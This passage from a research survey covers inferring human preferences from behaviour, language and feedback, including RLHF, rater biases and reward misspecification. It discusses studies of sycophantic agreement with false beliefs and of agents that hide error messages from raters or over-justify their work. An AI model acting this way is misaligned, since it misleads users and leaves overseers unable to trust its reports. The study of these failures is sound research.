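Using a stated belief requires that the student acted on it. Someone who thinks carefully for an interviewer may say "30 percent" and then go back to working as if the chance were 80 percent. An economist who put 30 percent into the model would again get the wrong limit of 3.3. Comparing forecasts with outcomes shows whether people's stated beliefs are accurate, but not whether people act on them.

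Surveys also measure only one of the unknowns. In the dentist example, a patient who states a probability of 0.3 may value avoiding a toothache at 3.7 or at 6.7, depending on whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.5. A smoker who states the health risks correctly isn't smoking out of ignorance, but may still be weak-willed or may think that smoking is worth it. Expectation surveys therefore help most with errors of belief and much less with errors in acting on beliefs.

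### Inferring rewards from conversation

Ordinary conversation mixes praise, commands and descriptions, and researchers have tried to infer rewards from all of these at once. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 208 people for a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen collecting coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to collect shapes, and then the teacher could send messages.

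Teachers praised or criticized what the learner had done in 63 percent of rounds, gave descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34 percent, and said what the learner should have done in only 6 percent. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The method turns each message into a sentiment score ζ and a list f of the features that the message is about. It then assumes

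ζ = f · w + noise,

where w holds the reward for each feature. For "good job", f counts the shapes that the learner has just collected. For a description, f marks the shapes that the teacher mentioned. Suppose the learner collects two pink circles and one blue square, and the teacher writes "Not a good move", which scores −10. Ignoring the noise, twice the value of a pink circle plus the value of a blue square is −10, and many combinations satisfy this. If the teacher then writes that blue squares are "high valued", with a score of 13, pink circles must be worth −11.5 on the same scale. The description resolves what the criticism left open.

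Sumers and colleagues built two learners on this formula and trained a neural network as a third. The first took messages literally, and the second also made assumptions about what teachers tend to leave unsaid. All three learned from new human teachers. The literal learner and the network did about equally well, and the second learner did almost as well as human learners, who had the advantage of seeing the score.

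*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,568 messages from 813 games about booking flights. In each game, one player had hidden preferences over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and had to tell an assistant which of three flights to book. The assistant then faced new sets of flights and could either guess or ask for another message.

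Their model starts from the observation that people choose their words as well as their flights. Someone who wants a flight that is both expensive and operated by JetBlue could call it "the expensive one" or "the JetBlue one", and the choice of words suggests what matters to them. The probability of a message u, given preferences θ and the set of flights M, is

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ).

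P_action covers messages meant to get the right flight booked now, and P_reward covers messages that describe the speaker's general tastes. The weight α (unrelated to the α in the gift example) measures how much the speaker cares about the present booking compared with later ones.

In an invented example, a traveller likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, and the same flight is best in both cases, so the booking doesn't show which taste the traveller has. If the traveller is only identifying the flight, the probability of saying "the JetBlue one" is 0.5 with either taste. If the traveller is describing their tastes, it is 0.8 for the JetBlue fan and 0.1 for the other. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.30, so the message favours a taste for JetBlue by about 2 to 1. In the actual tests, the full model was 12 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language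 only as a description of actions. These tests used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best, so the gain may be different for people who express themselves badly.

In both experiments, the researchers told the speakers what to want, so the speakers could not be wrong about it. They also rewarded the speakers when the listener did well, which gave them a reason to be honest. An observer of ordinary life has to assume that speakers know what they want and are honest, and the same equations can give wrong answers when either assumption is false. A traveller who asks for JetBlue because she wrongly thinks it is the cheapest will appear to like JetBlue. Even the meaning of "good job" depends on a theory of the speaker. Sumers and colleagues take it as praise for what the learner did, but mention an alternative in which teachers respond to what the learner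 seems to be *trying* to do.

### Language models as a source of shared assumptions

In 2018 it seemed that somebody would have to write such theories of the speaker by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann saw judging other people's irrationality as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find effortless is often hardest for machines. A sensible planner would have to account for, for instance, anchoring that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

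Armstrong's 2017 essay extends the anchoring example to show the knowledge involved. Offering less for a product after hearing a low random number is a bias. Armstrong considers offering less because the seller has insulted you to be somewhere between a bias and a reasonable response. If the insult and the offer will also be broadcast to the world, he considers the lower offer perfectly rational. The offer falls in all three cases, but we judge it differently depending on whether we think the cause *ought* to matter to the buyer. He concludes that rationality is mostly a theory about what doesn't matter. Logic can't supply that theory because, as one reader noted, somebody who enjoyed being anchored could rationally pay extra for it.

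Human writing is full of such judgements, and language models learn from it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave a set of psychological tests to several models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer it could work out. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so its failures are poor evidence of what models can't do now. Its successes are already evidence against the idea that programmers must spell out how people interpret one another.

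High scores on tests of this kind don't count against the theorem. The answer key comes from people, so a high score means that a model interprets characters as people do. The theorem doesn't rule that out, since people also rely on shared normative assumptions to interpret one another.

In an imaginary society, people believe that nobody ever makes a mistake, but apart from what they say and write, they behave exactly as we do. They explain the student's missed deadlines by saying that the student enjoys missing them. A language model trained on their books would give the same explanation, and would predict which days the student works just as accurately as a model trained on ours. The two models would differ because the writers made different assumptions about people, not because either group observed the student better.

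A language model can supply a rough version of P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, by judging, for example, whether a student who keeps missing deadlines is more likely to be overconfident or indifferent. This is a large practical gain because designers no longer need a separate rule for each bias. They can replace thousands of small normative assumptions with a single broad one, but they still have to assume that the interpretations people would give are correct. Training a model to predict text teaches it what people *say* about someone's wants, and the text alone isn't enough to determine where those people are wrong.

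People sometimes share the same mistaken beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary intuition had missed them. A model trained only on writing from before those discoveries would probably have mistaken some consistent errors for preferences. Some biases are presumably still missing from today's writing.

A language model can also interview the person directly instead of relying only on what other people have written. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 people for two hours each about their lives. A language model given a person's transcript then answered a large social survey on their behalf. It matched the person's answers 85 percent as well as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later.

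This is impressive as prediction, but accuracy is again measured against what the person says. If the student mistakenly tells the interviewer that half days are usually enough, a model that repeats the mistake counts as accurate. An interview is more useful for inferring values when the interviewer asks separately how likely the student thought success was, what a finished paper would be worth compared with the free time, and whether the student would make the same choice again knowing the odds. The interviewer still has to decide which answer to believe when they conflict. A two-hour interview also goes well beyond Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, so it may create new preferences.

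If the interviewer is a language model, how it handles conflicting answers depends on the text its developers collected and on further training, which often uses ratings of its replies by people who don't represent everyone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller attributed the difference to their cultures' ideas of what a person is, not to one group knowing more than the other. A model that has learned mostly from one group may interpret members of the other using assumptions they don't share, and correct predictions of their behaviour would not reveal the problem.

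## Asking for feedback instead of watching

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to judge a system's outputs instead of watching how people behave. People usually choose the better of two outputs, though they may also rate outputs individually. The developers fit a reward model to these judgments, then train the system to score well on that model.

### How RLHF works

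Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It repeats four steps:

1. The system acts and produces outputs, in this case video clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls them equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the person's choices.
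4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's policy so that its behaviour scores higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r(A) is the score of output A. If A scores 1 more than B, the person should pick A 73 percent of the time. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

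This is Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1 and two actions, picking A and picking B. RLHF therefore assumes a planner for judging, in which people tend to pick the better output and make random mistakes, mostly when the outputs are close in quality. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people also err when the difference is obvious, so they added a 10 percent chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95 percent.

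The method needs little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1 percent of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, even though it was unclear how to write a reward function for one. With language models, people usually compare whole replies to a prompt.

### A label is also an action

The theorem still applies when people are asked for feedback, because giving a label is itself an action. Each situation is a pair of replies on a screen, and the possible actions are clicking the left one or the right one. The rater's labels are a policy, and for any reward function there is a "labelling planner" that turns it into exactly those labels. A rater who always picks the reply they like less gives the same labels as someone with the opposite tastes who always picks the reply they like more. The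 greedy pair corresponds to a rater who enjoys the particular clicks they make and doesn't care about the replies.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same connection, describing preference statements as human actions and citing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Real raters also have aims beyond picking the reply they like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they wanted it to have.

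Lang and colleagues restate a proof that, if the Boltzmann assumption is true and β is known, the choice probabilities in comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence of events, up to a constant. This is enough to find the best policy. As with Cao and colleagues' result for observed behaviour, the guarantee depends on knowing the planner.

RLHF makes some errors easier to avoid. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so their lack of skill doesn't distort the reward function. Developers can also choose which clips to ask about. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than asking about random clips.

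As in Armstrong's 2019 agenda, it helps to ask about outcomes instead of plans. Suppose an assistant drafts a full-day and a half-day schedule and asks a student to compare them in advance. The student is overconfident, so full days seem worth 9 and half days 11. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the student picks half days 88 percent of the time, and the planning fallacy enters the reward model. If the assistant asks about outcomes, the student almost always prefers a finished paper without free time (worth 10) to a missed deadline with free time (worth 2). The assistant can combine such answers with the true odds of finishing under each schedule and recommend full days.

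### Other kinds of feedback as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the Boltzmann model to many other things that people do around a robot. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. Only the robot's behaviour has a reward, so a "grounding function" ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The person then chooses c with probability

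P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c)).

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The behaviour the person picks |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstration itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
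| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | The two signals | What the robot did (reward) or what the person had expected instead (punishment) |

The options a person rejected can reveal what they meant. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. If several kinds of feedback are independent given the reward function, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough idea of the reward.

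The formula requires an assumption about which options the person had in mind, and observers often can't see these. For example, someone might switch off a noisy cleaning robot because she doesn't know it has a quiet mode. An observer who assumes she chose between noise and silence will infer her preference correctly, but one who includes the quiet mode among her options will wrongly conclude that she prefers a dirty floor to quiet cleaning. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

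### Agreement over truth

Bradley–Terry allows only for random errors, so a reward model learns people's consistent errors of judgment as preferences. The best-known example is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

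Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can magnify this bias. Developers usually reward a high score but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of a reply y after training is

P(y) ∝ P_start(y) × exp(k × r(y)),

where k measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects it 62 percent of the time. The reply that agrees then scores 0.5 higher. If the model originally agreed half the time, it agrees 62 percent of the time after training with k = 1 and 88 percent with k = 4.

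Even when most raters favour agreement, training doesn't always make the model less truthful. Under weak training, the direction of the change depends on the log-odds of raters choosing agreement, averaged across pairs of replies. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and only 1 percent of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so training makes the model a little more truthful.

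Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

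In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question whether raters generally prefer replies that agree with the user. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the reply that agreed more, and how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

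| Dataset and raters | More agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crdworkers judging helpfulness | 35.5 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 28.4 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

The differences are small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' findings, since a bias can be weak on average but strong on particular prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model may learn to associate agreement with reward even from data in which the agreement was justified.

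Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would return the model to agreeing half the time. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but don't test it. To apply it, developers need to know which beliefs are false and detect when a reply endorses them. They must also assume that raters' preference for agreement is an error. That assumption is reasonable for quiz questions, but someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may simply prefer a kind reply.

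Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because they may share the prompt's mistake. If the student asks "Half days will be enough, won't they?" and then rates the answers, the belief that led to the missed deadlines also affects the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines a different source of bias, the rater's state, which could enter the reward model in the same way.

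### What raters cannot see

Lang and colleagues consider an AI agent that installs software while a rater sees only the log. The agent can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that making no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. If the rater sees no message and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the log hides a failure, they value the result at −0.6. The reward model then scores the hidden failure 4.4 points above the visible one, although it is actually 1 point worse.

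Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally prints no message, a suspicious rater may assume the agent did nothing. The agent can score higher by printing long reports that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that if events fully determine the observations, a policy that looks best to the raters but isn't actually best must show at least one of them. Compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse to the raters, it makes them overestimate its results more, sacrifices real value to make them underestimate its results less, or does both.

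Developers could try to model what raters see and believe. A rater who makes an observation o values it at

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to a sequence of events s, and G(s) is its true total reward. Two reward functions that produce the same averages for every observation also produce the same labels. If a successful installation looks identical whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, the labels reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that greatly favours hiding can fit them perfectly.

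Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity. Developers would have to find out or assume the beliefs of real raters.

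### Differences between raters

RLHF usually pools labels from many people, whose circumstances differ in ways that the reward model's input leaves out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families.

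Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant and the other 20 percent, the poorer students, gain 10. The information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average. But users prefer the response without it in 80 percent of the labels, so the reward model scores that response 1.4 points higher. If the poorer students gained only 3, the average would be −0.2 and leaving the information out would be better overall, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each output from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

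They also prove that Bradley–Terry ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context affects all outputs in the same random way. Otherwise, a mild preference held by many people can outweigh a strong one held by a few. Because the labels work like votes, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

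Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful reply (%) | Identified the more helpful reply (%) |
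|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, using a cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last row comes from a model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for reasons the model has no data on, and the cautious score is a value near the bottom of that range. Using the cautious score reduced the harmful choices by almost half. But it adds an assumption about how to settle disagreements, and it could hurt the poorer students if it led the chatbot to avoid anything that some users dislike.

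Recording which standard each rater applied would help only if raters applied each standard in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2025 work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters have substantial discretion over how to interpret principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often reach different judgements.

### Judging a decision by its regret

Standard RLHF's formula assumes that people compare the total reward received during each clip, but even a single rater with a full view may judge by something else. For example, one clip might end just before a speeding car hits a wall, while another shows a car escaping with a scrape. The formula favours the first clip because only the second contains any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

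*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge each clip by the regret of its decisions. The researchers taught participants a game in which a delivery van loses points for each move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Then 50 people gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The regret model predicted these choices better than the standard model, with a prediction loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people actually made, so even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained.

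Small differences in prediction can still matter for the inferred rewards. Under the standard model, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. But if this turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, the van does best by driving forever and avoiding its destination. Knox and colleagues prove that ideal regret-based preferences identify the best policies. With real preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving given enough data, and the regret model did so more often with less data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many researchers still train on real people's preferences as if they reflected total reward.

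Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how raters choose instead of changing the formula that models their choices. Showing people each clip's regret or total reward, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices towards the corresponding model. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. People trained in one game to use total reward still followed it more closely than untrained people when judging clips from another game. People trained to use regret did not, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them.

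This response to the theorem is unusual because it creates a known planner instead of trying to discover one. It also shows how much the labels depend on the interface. In these experiments, participants had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the training changed only how they applied them. When developers ask open questions to learn what people want, training raters could also change their answers about what that is.

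The choice between regret and total reward currently matters less for language models, because raters mostly judge single replies, where the two preference models largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more when people judge longer sequences of decisions.

### Narrow goals and continued correction

One defence of RLHF is that it doesn't need to find anyone's true reward function. Researchers distinguish ambitious value learning, which aims to capture a person's values well enough for a machine to pursue them by itself, from narrow value learning, which aims to learn what someone wants in a limited task. If the task is to summarise documents, a reward model only has to predict which summaries people will approve of. It can do this without separating what people want from the mistakes they make, so the theorem doesn't prevent it. When the model gets something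 wrong, people can object and supply new labels. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training stopped their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

This is a good defence when people can recognise a bad output and correct it before much is lost. But corrections are labels too, so they contain the same consistent errors. If an assistant asks the student to approve a schedule every month, the student will say each time that half days are fine. The rater who sees a clean log has nothing to correct. More feedback of this kind doesn't help, and training harder on it pushes the system further towards whatever wins approval.

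Adapting to a particular user can make this worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Feedback is also less informative when tasks are broader. A person can judge a summary by reading it, but their approval of an assistant's plan for the next year is weak evidence that the plan will turn out well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. For broader assistants, it proposes norms that fit the system's role and that the people affected have negotiated. Such a norm could forbid hiding error messages even if raters like clean logs. Someone must still judge whether an action meets the norm, but they can do so without first working out what one person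 really wants.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also write down the standard and have a language model apply it. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model compares outputs using written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human labels. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, which may avoid the biases of human raters. The principles and the judging model's interpretation of them then determine the assumption about what counts as a good output.

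Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how that interpretation can go wrong. They used AI judges to turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then used the criteria to train a small language model. Criteria that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant principle can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

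People can at least read a written principle and dispute it, which is harder with a bias spread across thousands of labels. They could revise "be supportive" to "be supportive, but correct false beliefs". An AI judge could then mark down a reply that tells the student half days are enough, because the odds are a matter of fact. The revised principle still doesn't determine how much weight the student's free afternoons deserve, so the people who wrote it or the judging model must decide.

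## Limiting the harm of a wrong assumption

Every method so far depends on some assumption about the person that behaviour can't confirm. Some false assumptions do almost no damage, while others lead the machine to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Researchers have therefore studied which errors are harmful, and how a machine should act when it may have made one.

### A good fit to the wrong reward function

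Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) give an example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly, and it would predict an even larger share of a longer plan. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but a slight mistake about how the work leads to the goal can push its accuracy below 99 percent. An observer who picks the more accurate model then wrongly concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks.

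Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable, but not reassuring, to object that the details of how someone works would reveal their goal. In language modelling, programs that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than programs built on grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory favours trees. The available data may also leave out the revealing details. For example, internet companies record people reading course notes but seldom record the exam or the job that follows.

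Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. They fitted two models to her choices. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that the task mattered less to her than avoiding the work. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave this a high probability. When she did the task, the first model's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because noise was now its best explanation for her choices on all nine days. An assistant that had relied on this model on day six might already have cancelled the task.

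### Which errors leave the reward function usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who assumes one planner, f, when the person really uses another, g. With enough data, the observer finds a reward function R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R),

where R is the true reward function. The strict test is whether R′ ranks all policies in the same order as R. A weaker test is whether the two have the same best policies.

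| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong but positive β | Any planner that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on variety | No simple description |

An observer who uses the Boltzmann assumption can therefore still learn what is best for people who don't follow the formula, as long as those people take the best action more often than any other in every situation. The overconfident student usually takes the worse action, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

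Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this pass-or-fail test with a distance d between reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, relative to what is at stake, and a large distance means that some choice between policies would be costly. The assumed planner f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions are true:

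1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. The two planners differ for at least one reward function.

The first condition limits the damage from the wrong assumption, and the second requires the method to work when the assumption is right. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that would be impossible under the assumed planner, and the fourth ensures that there is an actual mistake.

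### Small errors with large effects

Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper covers errors in the discount factor for planners that respond only to discounted totals, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational ones. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, and actions have some effect on what happens next, then f is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This means that some reward function that fits the behaviour is about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be.

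Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. This version uses invented numbers, and going straight is worth 1. The traveller discounts by a factor of 0.90 per step, but the observer assumes 0.91. The first row shows the true reward function.

| Reward on reaching the stop | Reward on the next step | Value of stopping, at 0.91 | Value of stopping, at 0.90 |
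|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| −180 | 200 | 2 | 0 |

At 0.91, all three reward functions predict the same choices, so the observer can't tell them apart. At 0.90, the third one makes going straight look better, which is the wrong advice.

In the example, an assistant that planned the same journey with the same false factor of 0.91 would still recommend the stop, because its error would cancel the observer's. The harm comes when someone corrects the discount factor or reuses the reward function for a task with different delays. Even then, the error matters only if large rewards nearly offset each other. If every reward is between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 changes the value of stopping by at most 0.1, so it can reverse only a very slight preference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the result, but the true one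 must remain among them.

Theorem 5 is the equivalent result for a mistake about the environment, even one that affects a single action in a single state. The paper's example is a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work the same way. The rewards below are one possible set of values.

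| Actual movement | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, stepping right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, stepping left is worth −1, and stepping up or down is worth 0, so A and B produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the best step is right under A and left under B. If an observer sees a person with reward function B step right on the slippery floor and thinks the floor is dry, the observer will infer that the person wants to go right on dry ground, when in fact the person wants to go left there.

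Small errors in measuring behaviour can also matter. With β = 1, someone who prefers cake to salad by 0.01 takes cake 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 percent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner whose output changes smoothly with the rewards can avoid this problem. Ignoring very small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can be large due to amounts that don't affect the choice. Under their distance measure, the reversal counts as a complete failure, although a person who cares so little about the difference loses almost nothing from the mistake.

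### When a better model gives a better reward function

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin with a similar warning in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the planner by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They measure error in the reward function by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

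The warning applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of observations, there is a planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one that makes the squared error more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1, with a parameter θ for how much they like high numbers. The person follows the Boltzmann formula except when θ is below 0.001, which makes them vastly more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the observer saw. That choice is overwhelming evidence of a low θ, but an observer who doesn't know about the exception will miss it. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the exception has to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

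Their positive result is

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person actually reaches. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition, a planner with a quarter of the divergence has half the bound on the distance between the true and inferred parameters. The condition is plausible for many choices, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

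They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula gives a limit of 8.9. For comparison, always taking the same action out of four has a divergence of only 1.4 from choosing at random. The bound guarantees that the divergence shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it doesn't show that an error of 0.01 is harmless.

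The experiments are more encouraging. In small mazes with simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to later rewards, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in Reddy and colleagues' study, these people tended not to allow properly for gravity. The estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

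The two pairs of results are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward function, and in their experiments only one number was unknown, such as the position of the pad. This rules out offsetting rewards like −180 and 200. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst case. They also object that distance between parameters is a poor measure, since two reward functions can have nearly equal numbers and opposite rankings. A designer can expect better models to help when the few quantities the person might care about are known, but has much less reason for confidence when fitting a large neural network to the rewards.

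### What past behaviour can predict

Checking an inferred reward function against behaviour in a new setting is also limited, because even a correct reward function may not be enough to predict that behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) find that an agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will do when conditions change, even if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent has correct beliefs about its usual environment.

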